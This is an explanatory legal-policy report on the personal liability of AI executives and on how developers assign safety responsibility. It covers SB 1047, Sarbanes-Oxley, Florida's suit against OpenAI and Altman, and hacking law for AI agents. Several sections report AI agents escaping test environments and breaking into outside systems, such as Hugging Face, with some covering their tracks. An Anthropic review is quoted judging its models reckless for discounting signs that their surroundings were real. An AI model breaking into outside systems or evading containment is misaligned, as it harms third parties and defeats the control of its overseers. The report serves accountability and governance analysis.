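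The start-up investor Y Combinator also warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that perjury requires an intentional lie, so good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions do not qualify. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agreed, and added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. It acknowledged that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the penalty, but suggested that a deliberate lie about risks this large might deserve criminal punishment.

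The bill's text mostly supports Wiener and Brookings. Chamber of Progress wrote that developers had to affirm that a model "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close to possessing" one. The June text required only reasonable assurance of this, and only from developers that wanted the exemption. A developer that was unsure could skip the exemption and follow the safety rules. Ball's email would hardly have shown that the model had a hazardous capability, because a model had one only if it made a catastrophe significantly easier to cause. Even if the email had shown this, the developer would have committed perjury only by certifying something it knew to be untrue or knew it had not established.

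Chamber of Progress was right that the bill threatened prison for a false certificate. Another fair objection was that a developer could seek the exemption before training, when it could only predict what the model would be able to do. The bill did give developers a cautious way to qualify, by determining that the new model would be no more capable than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had an exemption. The good-faith clause also gave some protection if the prediction proved wrong.

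Wiener's description of perjury as an intentional lie was slightly too narrow. An officer who certified, without checking, that the company had run all its tests could be guilty even if they did not know this was false, because they would know that they had not established whether it was true. Neither Wiener nor Brookings mentioned this rule. It is sensible for a safety certificate, since officers would otherwise be safest signing without reading anything.

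The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better legal argument against the clause. By August, the bill would have required an officer to certify an assessment of the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause, and of the risk that the safety protocol would not prevent them. The firm argued that these judgments were too imprecise to swear to, and that an officer might face prosecution for leaving out some severe but unlikely outcome. It expected lawyers to advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

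The fear of prosecution seems exaggerated, because an honest estimate is not perjury even if other experts disagree with it. The prediction about lawyers is more convincing. An officer rarely gets into trouble for mentioning too many risks, so a certificate could easily become defensive paperwork. The final bill's requirement to describe what the officer had reviewed would have helped a little, because it would have shown when an officer had listed many risks but reviewed little evidence.

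### An example: the ability nobody found

Suppose the July version of the bill had become law. In March, a developer's chief technology officer signs the annual certificate stating that the company completed every test in its safety protocol and that the model failed to break into a simulated electricity network. In June, outside researchers give the model new software tools, and it breaks into a similar network within a day.

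If the company ran the tests properly and the officer read the results, the officer has committed no crime, because the certificate accurately described what happened in March. Even if the tests were too easy, the officer did not lie about them, though their weakness could matter in a negligence claim against the company.

The officer is guilty if the model had already broken into the network in February and they had read the report. A prosecutor would look for the report and some sign that the officer had seen it, such as a reply asking the team to rerun the test without those tools. The officer is also guilty if they knew that the team had skipped a third of the tests to meet the launch date. The certificate would then have been perjury even if the researchers had found nothing in June, because the crime is the false statement, whether or not the model is dangerous.

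Suppose instead that the head of testing forged the results and the officer had no reason to doubt them. The officer is innocent, because they honestly believed the certificate. An officer who never asked for the results and assumed the tests had gone ahead has a much weaker defence, because they stated as fact something they knew they had not checked. That officer could have avoided the risk by writing that the head of testing had reported the tests complete, but that they had not seen the results. That statement would be true and would warn the state that nobody senior had checked the results.

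The discovery in June would not make the March certificate a crime. But the officer could not honestly repeat the assessment of the model the following year, and the developer would have to reconsider whether the model was safe to keep offering.

Under the final version, none of these false statements would have been perjury. The Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty from the company if its violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. The officer who knew about the February report would probably have risked only dismissal and any liability under other laws.

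### The Sarbanes-Oxley precedent

The best-known American law on officer certification, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, concerns company accounts. Congress passed it in July 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a publicly traded company to certify its quarterly and annual reports in two ways.

Section 302 requires each officer to certify that, based on their own knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, confirm that they have evaluated certain controls, and disclose serious weaknesses to the auditors and the board's audit committee. The financial regulator enforces this mainly through civil cases. Section 906 makes it a crime to certify a report knowing that it does not comply, with a maximum penalty of ten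 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the officer did so wilfully.

Section 906 therefore applies only to officers who actually know that the report is defective. California's perjury law can also apply to officers who know only that they have not checked, so SB 1047 would have covered some careless officers whom section 906 might not, though with a much shorter maximum sentence.

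Prosecutors have seldom used section 906. The first chief executive they charged under it was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and some testified that Scrushy knew about it, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2005. His case shows how hard it can be to prove what a chief executive knew, even when other senior executives testify. Prosecutors can also usually bring fraud charges instead, so the small number of section 906 cases does not prove that executives certify their accounts honestly.

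The law also led many companies to ask divisional managers and accountants to sign certificates of their own, because a chief executive cannot personally check the accounts of forty subsidiaries. Each level relies on the signatures below it. This can expose problems, because a regional accountant may refuse to sign until someone corrects a figure. It can also lead everyone to rely on a certificate that nobody has checked, as happened at TSB.

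Research on whether reporting improved is mixed. In June 2002, shortly before the Act, the financial regulator ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no clear market reaction to these statements, which suggests that investors learned little from them. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that shares in banking groups rose when their executives certified. Investors may have learned more from the banks' certifications because outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans.

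Share prices reflect what investors believed, so they can't establish whether the accounts became more accurate. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examined the accounts themselves and found that after 2002, companies did less to inflate their reported profits through accounting choices but more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Act also introduced stricter audits and a new regulator for auditors, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the signatures. But its results suggest that when a law makes one kind of misstatement riskier, managers may get the same result without making a false statement. A developer could similarly avoid commissioning a test that its officer would have to report.

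### Why model safety is harder to certify than accounts

Financial accounts mostly describe the past. An officer can compare a reported sale with a contract and a bank payment, and accounting rules specify when to count it. A safety certificate partly concerns what a model might do in future, for people the developer has never met. Brookings acknowledged that discovering everything an advanced model can do is difficult and that good practice for testing is still developing. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has that ability, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested with the wrong tools.

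There is also less agreement on what to measure. Andreessen Horowitz complained that auditors and developers had no standard measures of AI safety. The lack of standards was a serious weakness in 2024, although requiring certification arguably gives developers a reason to agree on some. American accounting standards similarly developed partly in response to laws requiring companies to publish audited accounts.

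A model can also change after an officer signs, because a user may retrain it or connect it to new software. Brookings noted that people had removed the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company may have to correct last year's accounts, but its customers cannot alter the transactions recorded in them.

These differences make it unwise to have an officer swear that a model is safe. They matter much less if the officer certifies which tests the company ran, what the results were, which safeguards it used and which doubts its staff raised. Someone can check each of those facts against a record, and a false answer would be about as easy to prove as a false sales figure. But a truthful certificate could describe a poor set of tests, so a regulator would still have to judge whether the testing was good enough.

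### What later state laws kept

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened an expert group, and much of California's next frontier AI law, SB 53, follows its work, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). These large developers must write and follow protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish reports about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

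SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not require a senior officer to certify compliance. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was also reasonable in the circumstances. In the electricity example, a company that had tested its model carefully would be protected, but one that sincerely claimed to have finished its tests without ever checking might not be. In either case, the company's chief technology officer would face no penalty under SB 53 and would not have to disclose what they had read before the company made the claim.

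New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also fines developers. Under the terms she announced, the fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed that June required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, as SB 1047 had, but it set no separate penalty for those staff if they did the job badly.

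## What personal exposure do AI executives face now?

As of December 2026, the main personal legal risk for an AI executive is a civil lawsuit. Florida is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and bereaved parents have sued Altman and the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI. Criminal liability is less likely, although Florida prosecutors are investigating OpenAI. American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is usually missing when an AI agent acts on its own, and the bills that would change this have not become law.

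### Florida's case against Sam Altman

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and Altman in a Highlands County court on 1 June 2026. His *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of promoting ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could encourage suicide, advise people on violence and make teenagers dependent on it. Nine of the complaint's ten counts name Altman.

| Count | Claim | What Florida must mainly prove | Names Altman? |
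|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices under Florida's consumer protection law | The defendants' practices injured consumers, exploited their lack of choice or were likely to mislead them | Yes |
| 4 | Unfair practices involving children's data | The defendants collected data from under-13s in breach of federal privacy rules | Yes |
| 5–6 | Negligence and gross negligence | The defendants did not take reasonable care or, for gross negligence, consciously disregarded a serious danger | Yes |
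| 7–8 | Strict liability for defective design and failure to warn | ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous or lacked adequate warnings | Yes |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI made false claims about teenagers' safety, and people relied on them | No |
| 10 | Public nuisance | The defendants' unreasonable conduct harmed public health | Yes |

American courts generally hold officers liable for civil wrongs they personally took part in, but not merely because of their position. The complaint therefore alleges that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and chose which features went into production.

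The most specific allegation in Florida's complaint concerns GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. Florida claims that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before a rival Google release and replaced months of safety testing with a one-week evaluation. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them. The complaint also claims that in December 2022 he assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, when it had not approved some of them.

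The GPT-4o allegation is the strongest against Altman because it concerns a single decision that he allegedly made himself, despite a warning. But Florida's account of his conduct draws heavily on press reports, especially a *New Yorker* article, so the state will need testimony or internal documents to prove it. The state must also connect the shortened tests to harm in Florida.

Some of the other claims are a poor fit for an individual. Strict liability normally falls on the business that makes or sells a product, and a chief executive doesn't personally do either. The complaint also quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which a judge may regard as ordinary sales talk.

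Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. A violation is wilful if the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, a standard close to negligence. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, although the court might well count far fewer. Altman might not have to pay his share himself, because Delaware law often lets companies reimburse officers who acted in good faith.

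Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) called naming the chief executive as a defendant an unusual escalation and predicted that the theory of personal liability would face real hurdles.

### The return to state court and the request for an injunction

OpenAI first moved the case to federal court, arguing that the complaint raised questions of federal law because it cited the federal children's privacy statute. The state had anticipated this argument and expressly disclaimed any federal claim in its complaint. In July it asked Judge Aileen Cannon to send the case back, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports. In September the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims, even those that rely on a breach of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's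 Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling decided only where the case would continue, so it gives no guidance on whether Altman is liable.

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order he requested would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT, and stop the chatbot from using first-person language and from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. In the motion, Uthmeier notes that OpenAI's leaders had publicly called for restraint, and says they had asked the government to "tie them to the mast".

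The motion also relies on several break-ins by OpenAI's agents and cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models misbehaved. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of the incidents investigated so far had caused no known harm outside the companies. OpenAI replied that it would work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry. The company had recently paused training of its most capable models until it could add safeguards.

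Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the requested injunction would cover Altman as well as the company. Naming him probably makes less difference than it seems, since an injunction against an American company normally also binds officers who know about it. An officer who deliberately disobeys one can be fined or jailed for contempt of court, and the company cannot take on a jail term for them. If the judge grants the injunction, contempt would be a more immediate personal risk for Altman than the damages claim.

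The case has not reached trial. Digital Policy Alert's case tracker, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), describes it as under deliberation and lists nothing after the September motion.

Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation. The state's Attorney General said in June that prosecutors had opened it after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in an April 2025 shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. Prosecutors have announced no charges against Altman. To convict him of helping the gunman, they would normally have to prove that he meant to assist the crime, and a chief executive is very unlikely to have known about one user's conversations.

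### Private suits against founders and chief executives

Families had brought similar claims before Florida did. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google and Character Technologies' two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, the founders argued that the court had no jurisdiction over them personally. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims against the companies proceed. She did not decide whether the founders were liable, but let Garcia gather evidence on jurisdiction. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving both questions undecided.

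Altman could raise the same objection in Highlands County, because he lives in California. Florida tries to answer it by alleging in its complaint that he personally took part in decisions that affected people in the state.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, avoided that difficulty by suing in California. *Raine v OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco that August, names Altman as a defendant and alleges that he rushed GPT-4o to market. Florida's complaint also relies on that launch and lists Raine among the people the model harmed. Both cases would therefore need much of the same evidence about what Altman knew and decided in spring 2024.

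A settlement can compensate a family without establishing anything about an executive's duties. OpenAI could also pay to settle the claims against Altman, as Boeing's insurers did for Boeing's directors. A state attorney general, who wants to change how the company behaves, has more reason to insist on a judgment, but states often settle too.

### Why hacking law fits AI agents badly

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta have also broken into outside systems. A person who did this deliberately would almost certainly be charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, but when an AI model does the hacking, identifying who at the company committed the crime is much harder.

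CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) reports that, under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that defendants knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. That is difficult here because nobody at OpenAI asked its agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a cybersecurity unit at the department, said he would not consider a charge under the present statute. He also doubted that an amendment would help much, because such laws are supposed to apply equally to every technology.

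Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout the reports about the breach, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but an employee who stole data and covered their tracks would have a guilty mind, which American courts could attribute to the company. Courts have no settled way to do this when a model commits the acts. Ohm accepted that criminal charges could be limited by the need to prove intent, a standard written for people. He urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

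Some lawyers think such incidents have now happened too often for AI companies to claim ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that only the first company whose agents did this could say it did not know they were capable of it, and that the excuse no longer works after a second, third or fourth incident.

Kajunju is right about what executives now know in general, since no head of a frontier developer can credibly claim to be unaware that agents sometimes escape. The warnings appear in newspapers as well as internal reports, which removes much of the advantage of staying uninformed. But the hacking statute concerns particular access to a particular computer. Even the offences that require only recklessness about the damage require the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally.

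Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests, each with a one-in-1,000 chance that an agent will break into someone else's system. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or more than 99.99%. The chief executive is almost certain that a break-in will happen, but does not know when or to whom. The builder of a long tunnel may be just as sure that some worker will be hurt, but we wouldn't usually say that the builder intended the injury. We would ask whether the builder took proper precautions. Repetition is therefore strong evidence of recklessness or negligence, but much weaker evidence that anyone intended a particular break-in.

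That makes it more useful in civil cases. Ohm suggested that victims could sue under state negligence law and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection regulator, could use its power over unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC can pursue individuals as well as companies. In January 2023 it finalised an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a data breach exposed the details of about 2.5 million customers. The order required Rellas to set up a security programme at any future company he led that held data on enough people. A similar order could oblige an AI executive to keep test networks isolated at any later employer, and it would not require proof of a crime.

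### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to close the gap in hacking law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The bill has not become law.

The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would set different liability tests for operators and developers, according to *US Senators Push AI Agent Liability Bill* (Yeh, 2026). An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and did not take reasonable measures to prevent it. Federal and state attorneys general could both bring cases.

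The first half of the developer's test would rarely be in dispute, because frontier developers test their models for hacking ability, publish the results, and so know that the models have it. A trial would mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is the usual question in a negligence claim. Hawley described the bill as aimed at "reckless" design, according to Roll Call, but negligence, unlike recklessness, does not require awareness of the risk. Prison for negligence would be a significant step in a field where experts still disagree about which safeguards are adequate.

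Murphy said that executives should be punished as well as companies, and could even go to jail. But the duties Yeh describes fall on operators and developers. If "developer" means only the company, a prosecutor would need another ground to charge its chief executive. American law punishes a person who helps or causes someone else to commit an offence, but usually requires intent. An executive who rejected a safeguard in writing would therefore be much more exposed than one who never asked whether the company had any. Congress could remove the advantage of not asking by adding a clause like section 37, which covers neglect by officers.

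The bill also faces political resistance. Roll Call reports that Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party. Other Republicans at the hearing mostly emphasised competition with China, while Democrats favoured mandatory safety standards.

### Two broader proposals

Florida has considered a much wider form of criminal liability. Under existing state law, anyone who counsels, aids or abets a crime is as guilty as the person who carries it out. Forkast describes a proposal to apply this rule to AI systems by judging their words and actions as if the software were an accomplice. Liability would extend to those who own, control, distribute or profit from the system.

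A chief executive could fall into several of those groups, but so could an employee who owns shares and profits from a chatbot without any say over how it behaves. Even the American responsible corporate officer doctrine requires that executives had the power to prevent the offence. Florida's proposal would be easier to defend if it applied only to people with that power. It would also need to specify how much help a system must give, because the same explanation of how a lock works may help a locksmith or a burglar.

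The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, would instead outlaw AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI. It too is only a proposal. *Reason* magazine argued in November that it would criminalise some of today's AI.

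Under a ban, a prosecutor would have to show that a company built a forbidden system, but not that anyone intended it to cause harm. Executives usually approve large training projects themselves, so their part in the decision would be relatively easy to trace. The difficulty would be defining a forbidden system, because an executive may not know before training whether a model will develop a forbidden trait.

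### Could section 37 apply to an AI company in Britain?

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 could already apply to some AI failures without proof that anyone intended them. Section 3 extends a company's general safety duty to people outside the company, and its wording does not exclude software companies. If an AI company breached that duty, its directors and senior managers could also be guilty of the offence under section 37.

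Suppose a developer in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, tests a model's hacking ability on a network connected to the internet. The model reaches a hospital's computers, but staff disconnect them before any patient is hurt. A prosecutor could argue that the test was part of the company's business and put patients in danger. As in *Chargot*, the prosecutor would not have to prove more than that risk. The company would struggle to show that isolating the network was not reasonably practicable, because disconnecting a network is a small burden compared with the harm an attack on a hospital could do.

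Repeated escapes would matter more here than under American hacking law, because neglect does not require knowledge. After several widely reported escapes, the director responsible for testing would have an obvious reason to ask whether the company's own network was isolated.

Section 37 has several limits in this setting:

- The risk must be to health or safety. A model that stole customer records or emptied bank accounts would not usually create one.
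- The Act mainly covers work in Great Britain. A test that an American developer ran in California would probably fall outside it, even if the model attacked a British hospital.
- The defendant must be an officer of the guilty company. If the head of an American parent company made the decision, a prosecutor would have to show that they were also acting as a director or manager of the British subsidiary.
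- Under *Boal*, engineers and team leaders are too junior, although section 7 could apply to them.

Harm from a released product is a harder case. If a chatbot encourages a user to harm themselves at home, the company's work contributed to the danger, but so did the conversation and the user's own circumstances. A court could read section 3 broadly enough to cover this, since offering the chatbot is the company's business. Or it might decide that Parliament did not intend a workplace safety law to regulate what people read on their phones. HSE has little experience assessing language models and may prefer to leave such cases to Ofcom. British prosecutors do not appear to have tested either argument.

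### The EU AI Act and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on the providers and users of AI systems. A provider can legally be an individual, but in practice every provider of a frontier model is a company. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no separate penalty for the provider's officers. Member states write the penalty rules for breaches that national authorities handle, so a country could in principle punish individuals as well.

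The accord that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 creates even less personal exposure. According to Roll Call, it states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and describes layers of controls and audits that companies should adopt. President Trump called it "morally binding". The executives signed it themselves, but their companies are meant to carry out the commitments, and breaking a moral commitment carries no legal penalty. Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the hearing the next day, said that voluntary commitments would not be enough and warned against "empty declarations".

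The accord could still become evidence. If a company publicly promised audits and then skipped them, the FTC or a state attorney general could argue it had misled consumers. An executive who signed the promise and knew the audits were not happening would find it hard to deny taking part.

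## Which people at an AI developer should carry the responsibility?

The chief executive of an AI developer should answer for releasing a powerful model. The heads of research, safety and security should answer for the work they control, and the board for checking that they all do their jobs. Developers' published rules only partly follow this pattern. Google and xAI do not name the person who decides, and OpenAI's safety advisers can only make recommendations.

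### Four tests for choosing people

It is fair and useful to hold someone responsible for a dangerous activity if they have the authority to stop it, receive the relevant information, control enough money and staff to make it safer, and cannot delegate the decision.

Authority matters most for fairness. Even the strict American doctrine in *Park* lets an executive argue that they were powerless. A legislator should consider the information a person is entitled to demand as well as what they receive, since an executive could otherwise escape responsibility by not asking. Control over money separates an airline's accountable manager from a safety chief who cannot pay for repairs. The fourth test stops a company from choosing who takes the blame. A chief executive may ask a colleague to study the test results, but should still make the decision.

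The table applies the tests to a typical developer, although titles and powers vary.

| Role | Can stop the activity? | Gets the information? | Controls money and staff? | Keeps the decision? | Suitable responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Yes, by overruling or replacing the chief executive | Only what managers send, unless it asks for more | Yes, through the budget | Partly, because it delegates daily decisions | Checking that the safety system works |
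| Chief executive | Yes | Mostly summaries, but can demand anything | Yes | Yes, if company rules forbid delegating it | Releases, and further training of dangerous models |
| Chief technology officer or chief scientist | Usually, for training and internal use | Yes | Yes, within the research budget | Mostly | Training and internal use |
| Head of safety | Rarely | Yes | Only their own team | No, if the role is advisory | Choosing good tests and reporting the results candidly |
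| Head of security | Usually, for networks and access | Yes, on security | Only their own team | Partly | Isolating test networks and protecting models from theft |
| Release approver | Yes, for releases | Depends on the safety team | Often not | Only if it is one person and not a committee | Releases, if senior enough |
| Researchers who run tests | Only a single test | Yes, first-hand | No | No | Reporting results honestly |

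Only the chief executive can pass all four tests for every activity. But the chief executive of a large developer will not know how an engineer has configured a particular network, so specialists need responsibilities of their own. Researchers should answer for forging or hiding a result, much as any British employee can be held to account under section 7, but not for a release they had no power to prevent.

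### Who decides at five developers

New laws increasingly treat developers' safety frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It therefore matters whom those frameworks put in charge.

Anthropic comes closest to giving a safety officer a veto. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a published risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer review and approve each report, and together they decide whether development and deployment plans can go ahead. The officer also approves relevant decisions about models, reviews major contracts and monitors whether the policy has enough resources. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two, but it appears to let either withhold approval.

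Anthropic's board normally learns of these decisions afterwards, as does its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Both must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create similar risks. In April, Anthropic also gave the Trust power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

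The officer may also help to build the models, which is a possible weakness. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post in 2024. Someone in his position has real power to stop a project but is partly checking his own work.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or anyone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the risks that remain after safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but it cannot "filibuster" a decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. On paper, the framework fails the fourth test because it sets no minimum rank for the person designated.

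The board is the main check and can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can also delay a release over safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

OpenAI's head of preparedness helps to determine when a model needs more safeguards or limits on its release (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but this falls short of a veto. It is unclear how much of the preparedness team remains. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, which the company disputes. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

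Meta identifies its decision-makers more clearly. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer oversees testing and safeguards, and must give the Director of Alignment and Risk enough money, staff and computing power. One clause lets either of them approve a release, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director reports to the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, who also leads the laboratory that builds the models, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang*.

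When Meta's employees report a breach of the framework, the report also ultimately goes to the same two officers, along with the company's internal governance team. At Anthropic, by contrast, at least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the approval of outside releases and high-risk internal uses to an "appropriate governance function." Google (2026) identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The framework's governance section says responsibilities are clearly defined at every level but does not list them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, calls this section thin.

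xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) provides for "risk owners", who must reduce particular risks and watch for serious incidents. It does not identify them, or the person who approves a release. xAI may temporarily shut down a dangerous system, but again the framework leaves open who would give the order. Both Google and xAI may assign these decisions clearly in private documents, which a regulator could demand but an injured outsider would struggle to obtain before suing.

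The frameworks are vaguer about who can halt training. Anthropic's two decision-makers have authority over development as well as deployment. OpenAI requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the company's highest risk level, so its leadership would have to decide whether training could continue. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking. Meta and xAI commit to developing models only with adequate safeguards or acceptable risks, but don't say who would stop a training run. Google requires adequate safeguards against misuse before the outside release of a model with dangerous hacking skills, but not before ordinary internal use or further development.

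### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives a fuller answer. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has separate headings for defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture.

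The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, into four jobs:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risk.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, who does not run research or products, supports and monitors them.
- Internal or outside auditors tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

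A company that assigns the jobs this way can generally assume it has met the requirement, but it may choose another suitable structure. It must also give the people in those jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

This division deals well with the conflict of interest at Meta, although Meta declined to sign the Code. Wang could own the risks, but someone outside his laboratory would have to monitor them at executive level. The same would apply to a chief scientist who served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. But the Code creates no personal penalties. If an executive did one of these jobs badly, the company could be fined and the executive might be dismissed.

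### One model, from training to an incident

Suppose a developer trains a model that turns out to be very good at hacking. The chief scientist is responsible for the training run because they see the early results and can pause the run. In the second month, a test suggests that the model can find unknown flaws in well-defended software. The chief scientist should pause the run and tell the chief executive, who decides whether to resume. The chief scientist should not decide alone because they have spent months trying to make the model succeed.

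An AI developer's engineers may want a new model to write some of their code before the model is ready for customers. The chief technology officer should answer for this internal use, because they control which systems the model can reach. An assistant that suggests corrections needs fewer precautions than an agent that can change the company's security software. Google's framework gives building internal security systems and automating AI research as examples of high-risk internal use.

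Two people should be responsible for testing a model. The head of safety decides which tests the model needs and reports whether the results are good enough. The head of security makes sure the model cannot leave the test network. If one person did both jobs, a late discovery that the network was insecure would delay their own safety results.

The chief executive decides whether to release the model, after reading the head of safety's advice in full. A committee can help, but one person should sign the decision.

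Three weeks after the release, a customer reports that the model has attacked a supplier's computers. The head of security runs the response and should be able to switch the model off without permission. The chief executive decides what to tell regulators and victims, after taking legal advice. The head of security should not make that decision alone, because disclosure may reveal their own mistake.

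OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups the company's safeguards into similar stages, with sealed test environments during research, monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. Assigning a person to each stage would make it easier to identify who should have acted when a safeguard failed.

### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. It also judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

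Under the division of responsibility above, the head of security is the first person to question. Before each test, they could have required someone to spend a few minutes trying to reach an outside website from the test environment. The people who set up the environment were best placed to find the fault, and those running the tests might have noticed unexpected outside traffic. These staff could have stopped a test, but probably could not have required every team to check its network. If a contractor managed the environment, the head of security would still have needed to check the contractor's assurances, as TSB's technology chief should have done with SABIS.

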